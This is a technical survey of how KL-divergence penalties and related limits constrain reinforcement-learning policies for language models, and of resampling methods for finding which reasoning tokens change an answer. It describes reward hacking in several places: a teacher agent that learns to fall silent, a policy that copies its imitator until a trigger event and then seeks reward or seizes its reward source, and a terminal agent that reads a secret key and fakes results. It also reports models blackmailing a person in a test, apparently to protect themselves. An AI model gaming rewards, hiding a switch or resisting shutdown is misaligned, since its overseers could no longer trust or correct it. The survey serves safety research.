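With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty replies, and the student did the same. The agent used a large part of its budget in the first few replies, after which staying silent added very little divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which again used budget only once and left room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies. It still used almost all of its budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

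GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First teacher is better | First teacher is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

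The judge thus preferred plain Mixtral to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but it takes little skill to see that a teacher who ignores the student is worse than one who answers.

### What 10 nats can pay for

Suppose an event has probability *q* under the reference policy. The cheapest way to make it certain is to keep the reference's relative probabilities for all the runs in which the event happens and drop all the other runs. Each remaining run becomes 1/*q* times as likely, so

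$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\frac1q$$

By the data-processing inequality, no policy can make the event certain with less divergence. A budget of 10 nats is enough to guarantee an event that happens once in *e*¹⁰, or 22,026, runs of the reference. With 20 nats, the event can be as rare as one in 485 million. If the agent needs the event in only half its runs, 10 nats is enough for an event as rare as one in 1.9 billion.

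A divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages 0.04 nats per token. Spread evenly, it would be hard to notice, like changing a series of even choices between two words to 64% against 36%. The same 10 nats concentrated at the start of a conversation can determine everything that follows.

Continuing to stay silent adds little divergence because a language model predicts each reply from the conversation so far. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that Mixtral leaves the teacher's first reply empty once in 1,000 conversations. It leaves the next reply empty 10% of the time after one empty reply, 90% after two, and 99% after three or more. Making the first reply empty adds 6.9 nats, the second 2.3 and the third 0.1. The next 20 add only 0.2 nats altogether, so the agent can stay silent for 23 replies on a budget of 10 nats.

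Halfway through such a conversation, the untrained Mixtral would also stay silent. An evaluator who compared the two models only at that point would find almost no difference between them, even though the untrained Mixtral would very rarely produce such a conversation on its own.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained their agents on conversations of 512 tokens without changing the total budget. The teacher's empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20, even though the average KL from Mixtral per token was halved, because more of the conversation came after the switch. The 20-nat agent in long conversations had the same average of 0.04 nats per token as the 10-nat agent in short ones, but was silent more often.

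### A small distance from the wrong policy

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the data, even though it is at most 10 nats away from Mixtral. They did not measure the agent's distance from those people, and transcripts with missing lines may be fairly common in text from the web. But using an imitation of a trusted person as the reference policy has a general problem, which is that an agent can stay close to the imitation and still be far from the person.

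Unlike ordinary distance, KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies that are both close to a third can be infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a certain file, while both the imitator and the new policy delete it with probability 0.005. The KL of the new policy from the imitator is zero, and the KL of the person from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. But the KL of the new policy from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

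Training an imitator reduces the KL of the person from the imitator. This heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to something people do, but hardly penalizes giving a little probability to something they never do. Reinforcement learning can then make that small probability much larger. For safety, the new policy needs a small KL from the person, but neither of the two distances designers can keep small guarantees this.

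More data can fail to solve the problem, even though a better imitator should rule out more of what people would never do. Theorem 1 of the paper shows why this can happen even with an ideal learner. The learner is Bayesian and considers every computer program that could be producing the person's actions. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the data.

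Now take an event that has never happened before but is easy to describe, such as the calendar reaching the year 2030. The proof runs as follows:

1. For every program in the learner's collection, construct a second program that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards pursues as much reward as possible.
2. The second program needs some extra code, for recognizing the event, computing the reward and searching for a good plan. Call the length of this code Δ bits. The second program's initial weight is then at least 2^−Δ times the first program's.
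3. Until the event happens, both programs predict the same actions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. Added up over all pairs, the reward-seeking programs therefore have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when the event arrives.
5. The imitator thus gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL of that policy from the imitator can't exceed Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

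An agent can copy the imitator exactly until the event, which uses none of its divergence budget, and then switch to different behavior. Even if the people who supplied the training data would certainly never behave this way, the imitator can't rule it out, because the data doesn't include what they do after the event.

Extra data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, there is always a later date with a short description. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

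The theorem doesn't mean that 10 nats would be enough for such a switch in practice. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. That is far more than in the silent-teacher experiment, but only 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. No real system can run the ideal learner, because it needs unlimited computation. The theorem also matters for safety only if maximizing the reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it is, because a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that supplies it.

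The experiment shows that an agent can use a modest budget to move an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. The theorem also relies on high-reward plans being generally simple, but the experiment doesn't show this, because silence would be a simple pattern whatever the reward.

### Why total variation would be worse

Total variation does obey the triangle inequality, but Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting it would be worse for safety, even with the trusted person as the reference. Under such a limit, only actions that lead to the highest possible expected reward become more likely.

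Moving one percentage point of probability uses the same amount of total variation whichever plan receives it. The optimal policy therefore moves as much probability as the budget allows to the highest-reward plan, however unlikely that plan is under the reference. If the reward is flawed, that plan may be the one that exploits the flaw most fully.

KL divergence depends on how unlikely the plan was originally. Raising a plan's probability from 10% to 11% gives a KL divergence of 0.0005 nats. Raising it from one in a trillion to 1% gives 0.22 nats, about 400 times as much, although the total variation is 0.01 in both cases.

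### An imitator that asks for help

The paper proposes keeping KL and changing the imitator. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models, so an action keeps some probability if even one plausible model allows it. A pessimistic imitator keeps only the more plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

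Suppose three equally plausible models make the following predictions.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Wait | 40% | 49% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| Delete the folder | 0% | 1% | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 40% |

A policy that always deletes the folder has a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.07), or about 2.7 nats, from the average, but its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite.

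If the set of plausible models includes a correct model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL from the person therefore can't exceed its KL from the imitator, so a policy that stays within a KL budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the person. Designers can make the chance of dropping the correct model as small as they like by keeping enough models, provided the original collection included it.

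In the example, the imitator would ask for help 40% of the time. An earlier result by Cohen and other colleagues shows that these requests become rare, in the sense that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over an endless run. But designers would still need to keep someone available to answer. The models may also disagree so much that no policy has a small KL from the imitator, and the agent must then be free to decline to act.

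Nobody knows how to build a practical version, which is the largest obstacle. One could train several networks and take the lowest of their probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that any such method would limit how far a system can surpass the people it learned from.

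A LessWrong comment on the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggests applying the penalty at several scales, so that a text has to look normal both token by token and in summary. Under the data-processing inequality, a summary's KL can't exceed the full text's, so giving both the same budget would add nothing. A smaller budget for the summary could help, though the designers would have to know which summary to use. For example, an agent might have 10 nats for its choice of words but only 0.1 for whether the teacher answers at all, which would leave it free to vary its style while tightly limiting how much it could raise the probability of silence.

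### Capping how much more likely an event can become

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantilizer, in 2015. The forum essay *When to use quantilization* explains that a quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by each action's probability under the reference. With *q* at 1%, it picks from the best 1% of the reference's choices.

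No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If an accident happens in one run per million under the reference, a 1% quantilizer causes it in at most one run per 10,000. The same factor limits the expected amount of any hidden harm, even if the designers never thought of it. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this cap can achieve a higher expected reward. Methods that subtract a penalty from the reward and then choose the single best action don't give this protection, because all the hidden harm might lie in that one action.

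A cap on the probability ratio is stricter than a limit on KL. If no run can become more than 100 times as likely, the KL is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a policy with a KL of 4.6 nats can raise an event's probability from one in a billion to about 25%. A 1% quantilizer, which caps the ratio at 100, can raise it only to one in ten million.

The cap has to apply to the whole run, because if each of 256 tokens could become up to 1.1 times as likely, a complete text could become about 40 billion times as likely. Like a KL budget, the cap also doesn't correct faults in the reference. If an imitator gives a harmful action more probability than the person would, a quantilizer's cap is applied to that higher probability.

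Quantilizing is the right choice only under certain assumptions. The essay considers a case in which hidden harms can be very large but hidden benefits can't. If the possible harm is limited too, choosing the best action or imitating the reference may be better, depending on the numbers. If the reference's actions can cause unlimited hidden harm, only exact imitation provides any guarantee. Even in the favourable case, the reward must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify the risk of departing from the reference. The essay leaves open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

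### When a tiny divergence brings a huge reward

The silent teacher had a reward of at most 1 per reply. If the reward has no upper limit, an agent may be able to exploit errors while using almost none of its KL budget. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this depends on how common extreme errors are under the reference policy.

They write the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. In that case, for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

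The policy almost always follows the reference but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose it produces an error larger than *t* with probability 10/*t*, which adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference produces such an error with probability 1/*t*², with a light tail, where the probability is *e*^−*t*.

| Error larger than | Probability under the new policy | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
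|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL approaches zero as the errors become rarer and larger, even though the gain in proxy reward stays the same. The KL stays near 10 nats with the light tail, however the policy divides the gain between frequency and size. The chi-squared penalty from the insulin simulation would stay near 100 in both heavy-tailed cases. The result also holds for KL between occupancy measures, so comparing states instead of actions wouldn't help.

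A policy in the bottom row acts unusually in one run out of 100,000. It can't do much harm if harm is measured on a bounded scale, but it is no more useful than the reference, and the designers can't tell this from the proxy reward. The paper's title refers to this lack of real gain and to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the KL would more likely both keep rising, and the true value might rise too. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit. Suppose an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits an error and how large the error is. To exploit larger errors within the same limit, it has to exploit them less often or let quality fall. Once the proxy reward is very large, letting quality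 fall loses less of that reward than exploiting errors less often.

They prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit if the error and the true value are both light-tailed, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition, and they say real reward models seem to violate it.

To see which case applies in practice, they studied two reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chatbot with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions had light tails, although Starling's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only about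 0.02.

This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors, and future rewards may come from other sources, such as sales or clicks. Designers can prevent this failure by capping the reward, but as the silent teacher shows, a cap doesn't prevent reward hacking in general.

### Does KL restrain plans or only sentences?

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks whether limits on divergence explain why language models rarely produce the bizarre solutions that older game-playing systems did. Its example of a bizarre solution is a device that gets someone out of a burning building by blowing up the building.

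A reply to the post argues that KL works mainly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text from turning into gibberish but does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model can still write long, well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking.

The post partly defends current training methods, which make good actions more likely in small steps and limit how much the action probabilities change in each step. A model trained this way is unlikely to blow up the building unless similar actions have worked for it before. The post adds that this reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that designers would really want to minimize changes in outcomes.

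Whether KL restrains plans depends on the total divergence over the whole text. A total budget of 10 nats restrains plans as much as sentences, because the divergence in the model's choice of plan cannot exceed the total. But a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens at 0.04 nats per token accumulates 400 nats, which is enough to make almost any plan certain. The reply is right about long texts under a loose per-token penalty. The defence has a similar gap, since many small updates can add up to a large change, and each successful hack during training makes the next one more likely.

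### KL penalties in current training

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. This is no longer true, especially for models that learn to reason or use tools. Developers often train these models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, describes how developers' use of the KL penalty has changed. The first project to train language models on human preferences set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted the penalty weight during training to stay near it. Later developers used a small fixed weight, and many recipes for reasoning models then dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

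Other developers' reports show the same trend, with exceptions:

- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a per-token KL penalty towards a reference model but varies its strength by subject. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can give better results.
- *GLM-5* (2026) removes the penalty from its reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". In a final stage, it trains the model towards its own earlier versions to recover skills that it lost along the way.
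- *AGPO* (2026) tests three weights on a mathematics model. On problems from a 2024 competition, the model solves 30.1% at the first attempt with no penalty, 29.2% with a weight of 0.0005 and 28.5% with 0.001. Without the penalty, however, performance declines noticeably if training goes on for hundreds of steps.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses a small penalty for the first 80 steps and then removes it. Without that penalty, the model's choices lost most of their variety within 40 steps and its accuracy stopped improving early.

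These developers chose their penalties to make training faster or more stable, and their stated reasons have little to do with safety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that once the penalty weight is zero, the training objective no longer refers to the base model.

Many recipes still limit a different divergence, between the model being trained and the slightly older version that produced the latest practice runs. The two versions can diverge when an agent takes many steps or when training and text generation run on different software. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used no KL penalty when training agents to work in a computer terminal. Their method ignores a token in training if its probability differs by more than 0.1 between the two versions. According to Lambert, who worked on the project, a small KL penalty had made training collapses less severe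 but also lowered the reward.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a case where a KL penalty was essential. When the reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO, a common training method, got worse over time without the penalty. But this penalty, too, compared the model with the version that had produced the data, since the experiment had no separate reference model.

A limit of this kind restricts each change relative to the current model. Ten successive changes of 0.1 could raise a token's probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1, with every change inside the limit. The limit can keep training stable without keeping the final model close to the starting model.

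Lambert gives two reasons why dropping the KL penalty may matter less than it seems. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, and reinforcement learning tends to find solutions fairly close to the starting model because the model learns from its own outputs. However, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases of reward hacking in a brief check of their trained agent. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's own files. It called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholders and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, and the check doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented them.

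## Reasoning text: tokens that change the answer and rewordings that do not

A language model that reasons in writing makes hundreds or thousands of small wording choices before it answers, and most of them do not change the answer. Researchers can look for the ones that do by cutting the text off at some point, letting the model continue it many times, and comparing the answers. This directly estimates how much a choice matters, which is usually the hardest factor of the performance difference lemma to obtain.

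### Resampling from every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They search for such tokens as follows:

1. The model writes one complete answer.
2. At every position, they list up to ten tokens that the model could have written there with a probability of at least 5%.
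3. They put each of these tokens in place and let the model write 30 continuations.
4. A second model reads the final answer from each continuation.

This gives an outcome distribution for each position, which weights the answers that follow each token by that token's probability. For example, suppose the model writes one token 60% of the time and then reaches answer A in 90% of continuations. The other 40% of the time, it writes a different token and then reaches A in 20% of continuations. The probability of A at that position is 62%.

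To find abrupt changes, Bigelow and colleagues measure how far the outcome distribution at each position is from the one at the start. They then use a statistical model to fit straight segments to the resulting curve and estimate whether and where it breaks.

They tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. An abrupt change occurred in 63% of the answers on a task of joining the last letters of names and in 43% on multiple-choice exam questions. The figure was 27% to 32% on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions that require combining several facts. It was 7% for short stories with two possible endings and zero for keeping track of a flipped coin.

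In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia", and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. Continuations with "Robin" in that position mostly led to a different answer. Other forking tokens look trivial. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis, although the parenthesis only added information that the solution didn't need.

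Even when a fork is unlikely at any one token, the chance of at least one grows over a long answer. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that the average chance of completing an answer without a major fork is between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. For a question with two possible answers, they count a shift of at least about 42 percentage points as a major fork.

### Sudden drops in the chance of success

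Models newer than GPT-3.5 show similar jumps. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers ran 64 continuations from each position and looked for tokens at which the chance of a correct answer fell by more than a threshold that allows for sampling error. The smallest drop that could count was 18 percentage points.

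In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was factorizing 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3. Most continuations from there gave a wrong answer. In another, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at a later one, though neither token was the arithmetic error. The chance rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work. About a third of the texts with such a drop still ended in the right answer.

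Ko and colleagues also resampled failed texts from just before and just after the first drop. On one set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% when the token at the drop was resampled and 23% when it was kept.

However, some of the reported drops are probably noise. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of them occurred at tokens the model had chosen with a probability above 99%. The chance of success before a token is an average over everything the model might write next, so a token with a probability of 99% can lower it by at most one percentage point. With 64 continuations per estimate, roughly one position in 360 would pass the test by accident if the true chance of success stayed at 50%, and the test covers every position in 1,610 texts. Training models to avoid these near-certain tokens also helped least, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of changing such high-probability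 choices.

By the same reasoning, any token that a model writes with probability *p* can change the probability of an answer by at most 1 − *p*. A single token can therefore decide the answer only if the model had a real chance of writing a different one. Uncertainty about the token doesn't mean the token affects the answer, because the model could have written either of two words that lead to the same result.

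### Resampling importance and counterfactual importance

Resampling every token is expensive for models that reason at length, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, work with sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences, and compared three measures of a sentence's importance:

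- Forced-answer importance interrupts the model before and after the sentence, makes it answer at once, and compares the answers.
- Resampling importance lets the model continue to the end. It compares 100 continuations that keep the sentence with 100 in which the model writes a new sentence in its place.
- Counterfactual importance makes the same comparison but counts only the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning. A separate program judges this from numerical representations of the two sentences.

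In each case, the measure is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. For counterfactual importance, it is

$$\text{importance}(S)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A\mid T\not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A\mid S)\big)$$

where *A* is the final answer, *S* the original sentence, *T* its replacement, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning.

The restriction matters because a model often rewords the same idea. Suppose 90% of continuations are correct if the model keeps a sentence and 20% are correct if it writes something with a different meaning. The counterfactual importance is 1.36 nats. If 80 of the 100 new sentences repeat the original idea, 76% of the resampled continuations are correct, and the resampling importance is only 0.08 nats. But the counterfactual estimate is noisier because it uses only the other 20 continuations.

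Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back to an earlier step had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that calculate or recall facts. But when the model was forced to answer partway through its reasoning, calculations shifted the answer most. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but once the plan is set, the model will usually carry out that calculation anyway.

For example, one problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits, overlooking the leading zero. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forced answers do not show this change, because the model had not yet done any of the calculations the new plan required.

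Bogdan and colleagues found the same ranking of sentence types in a second model, with 8 billion parameters. Both results come from the same ten problems, which they chose because their outcomes were uncertain. In an easy problem, perhaps no sentence matters much.

### When the outcome is an action

A model can also bring a deleted idea back later in its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea was absent from the rest of the text, and only then compared outcomes. They applied this method to a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to protect themselves. A judge model sorted each response into one of six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the situation, and the researchers compared how often each category occurred.

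Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly changed the outcome. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats across four models, which by Pinsker's inequality limits the average change in the probability of blackmail to about four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalizations than causes. The result doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, since the situation that might prompt it was still in the model's instructions.

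They also found that the replacement text has to be something the model might have written itself. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced in that context had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

Some influences are spread across the reasoning, so no single sentence stands out as important. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions after reading a hint that favoured a wrong answer. Macar and colleagues selected 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They gave the opening sentences of each to the same model without the hint, let it finish 100 times, and repeated this with longer openings. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint worked partly by making the model question itself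 less often, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. A side objective could influence a decision in the same way, and a search for forking tokens would then find nothing.

### Masking a token

A cheaper test leaves the rest of the text as it is. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, wanted to improve GRPO, which gives every token in a solution equal credit for the result. They replace one token at a time with a meaningless placeholder and check how much the model's prediction of the final answer changes. If *p* is the distribution over answers with the full text and *q*ₜ the distribution with token *t* masked, the token's importance is *I*ₜ = KL(*p* ‖ *q*ₜ). Pinsker's inequality then gives, for any set *S* of answers,

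$$|p(S)-q_t(S)|\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,I_t}$$

*S* can be the set of answers that an automatic checker accepts as correct. If a token's importance is 0.0002 nats, masking it changes the predicted chance of a correct answer by at most one percentage point.

The bound is valid, but it covers only the effect of masking. Masking only the word "decimal" in sentence 13 of the base-16 problem would leave the converted number and the calculation that leads to 19 in the model's context, so its prediction would probably stay the same. Yet the decision to convert the number determined most of what followed. Low importance therefore doesn't show that the model would have reached the same answer if it had written something else and continued from there.

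Repetition causes a similar problem. If a text states a result twice, masking either copy alone may not change the answer, while masking both could. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the placeholder makes the text differ from the model's usual input.

They tested their importance scores on 500 solutions by replacing tokens with the model's second choice, letting the model finish, and recording whether a correct answer became wrong. The scores identified more of the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong than entropy did, which measures only how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens. Using the scores to distribute credit among tokens in training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 51.3 to 53.7, while random weights gave 51.1.

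### How much of fine-tuning is style

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that fine-tuned chat models mostly choose tokens that their base models also rank highly. They had chat models answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining positions, which they call shifted, made up roughly 5% to 8% of the text, depending on the models.

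Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Here". The two models usually agreed on the tokens that stated facts. They also differed less as the answer went on, because the base model was continuing a text that already read like an assistant's reply.

But the frequently shifted tokens also include "sorry" and "cannot", which begin refusals. Opening a reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" can determine whether the model helps, yet this change adds no more to a count of shifted positions than a friendlier greeting does.

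Reinforcement learning changes even fewer tokens. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) gives two example answers in which only 14 or 15 tokens changed rank. In *RAST* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter base model matched its trained version on 95% of the trained model's text.

The most detailed follow-up, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Fine-tuning on example solutions changed the token probabilities at many more positions.

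The team then tested whether the few differences mattered. One model wrote the solution, but the other chose the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. The table gives the results for a 2024 mathematics competition, counting only the swaps that changed the token.

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
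|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

Swapping fewer than 40 tokens per solution was enough to produce or remove SimpleRL's whole improvement. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the improvement didn't depend on a single token.

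The base model's choices at the swapped tokens were mostly sensible, and a human reader would often have considered the two options equivalent. Together, though, those choices made the solution go wrong, so nobody can tell from the wording alone that a change is only stylistic.

Lin and colleagues' 2023 ranking would also have missed most of these differences, because it does not count a position as shifted when the trained model's first choice is among the base model's top three. Even where the divergence was high, this was the case more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

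### One decisive token and fifty harmless ones

Suppose a model is solving a problem about drawing cards, and at one point it has to write either "without replacement" or "with replacement". It gets the right answer 95% of the time if it writes "without" and 15% of the time if it writes "with". The reference policy writes "without" in 15 runs out of 16 and is therefore right 90% of the time. A second policy, otherwise identical, writes "without" in 1 run out of 16 and is right 20% of the time.

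A third policy makes this choice exactly as the reference does but prefers "so" to "thus", which doesn't affect the answer. At fifty positions, the reference writes "thus" in 15 of 16 runs, while the third policy writes it in 1 of 16.

At each position where a policy differs from the reference, the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\ln 15+\tfrac1{16}\ln\tfrac1{15}=2.37\text{ nats}$$

| | One decisive token | Fifty stylistic tokens |
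|---|---|---|
| KL at each changed position | 2.37 nats | 2.37 nats |
| KL over the whole text | 2.37 nats | 118 nats |
| Right and wrong answers, reference | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% |
| Right and wrong answers, tested policy | 20% and 80% | 90% and 10% |
| KL between answers | 1.36 nats | 0 |

A total KL budget of 10 nats would rule out the harmless policy and allow the harmful one. The largest divergence at any one position wouldn't distinguish the two policies either, because all 51 changes are the same size.

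An evaluator would have to establish that the fifty changes are harmless. With 100 continuations for each word, the difference between two success rates near 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Fifty changes that each lowered accuracy by one point would all look harmless, but together they could lower it by as much as 50 points. Detecting a one-point difference at a single position would take about 7,000 continuations of each word. Making all fifty changes at once and comparing the final answers requires fewer continuations, but it doesn't show which changes matter.

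### The cost of resampling and the choice of outcome

Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse one answer. This cost only about $2 with GPT-3.5, but the number of tokens grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more starting points and longer continuations. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of computing on A100 processors, or about two and a half hours per text. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of an average-length solution in *Thought Anchors* takes about 30 million tokens. Sampling them from every token would take almost 900 million.

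The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a shortcut that estimates the chance of success at both ends of a passage. If the two estimates differ, the method halves the passage and repeats until it reaches single tokens. It can miss a drop if a later rise cancels it out, as in the text where Qwen3-4B corrected itself.

Rare outcomes are also hard to measure, because a harmful act with a 1% chance of occurring may well not appear in 100 continuations.

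Most of these experiments also reduce the outcome to a final answer, which can be checked automatically but leaves out almost everything else in the text. Two solutions can both end in "19" when one contains a valid argument and the other a lucky guess. Macar and colleagues describe outcomes somewhat more broadly in their blackmail experiment, using six categories.

Suppose an evaluator records only which supplier the purchasing assistant recommends. If a sentence in the assistant's reasoning leads it to tell Alder a competitor's price, but it would have recommended Alder anyway, resampling would give that sentence an importance of zero. To detect the sentence's effect, the evaluator would also have to record what the assistant told each supplier.

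## Tool-using agents: accidental drift and pursuit of a second goal

When an agent strays from the usual way of doing a task, it may be pursuing a second goal, or it may just be unreliable. An agent with no second goal still takes different steps on each attempt, because language models generate text partly at random, and some attempts fail. A single failed run seldom shows which explanation is right.

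### Straying from the usual tools

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied such failures in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and software tasks. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks, three times each. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The model's ability and the task's difficulty were the same in every run of a pair, so neither can explain the difference.

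Lee defines a task's canonical path as the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs. To stop a model's own habits from setting the standard, Lee leaves out successes by models of the same family when scoring a run. The set ignores the order of the calls and what the agent asked each tool to do. If *U* is the set of tools in a run and *C* the canonical set, the run's adherence is

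$$A=\frac{|U\cap C|}{|U\cup C|}$$

One task, creating a milestone in a GitHub project, has three canonical tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. A run that uses exactly these three tools scores 1. If a run fetches the data, tries one non-canonical tool and then gives up, it scores ¼, because the canonical set and the run's set contain four different tools between them and share only one.

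On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a gap of this size is associated with a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. The effect is modest, and in about 40% of the pairings the successful runs did not adhere more closely than the failed ones.

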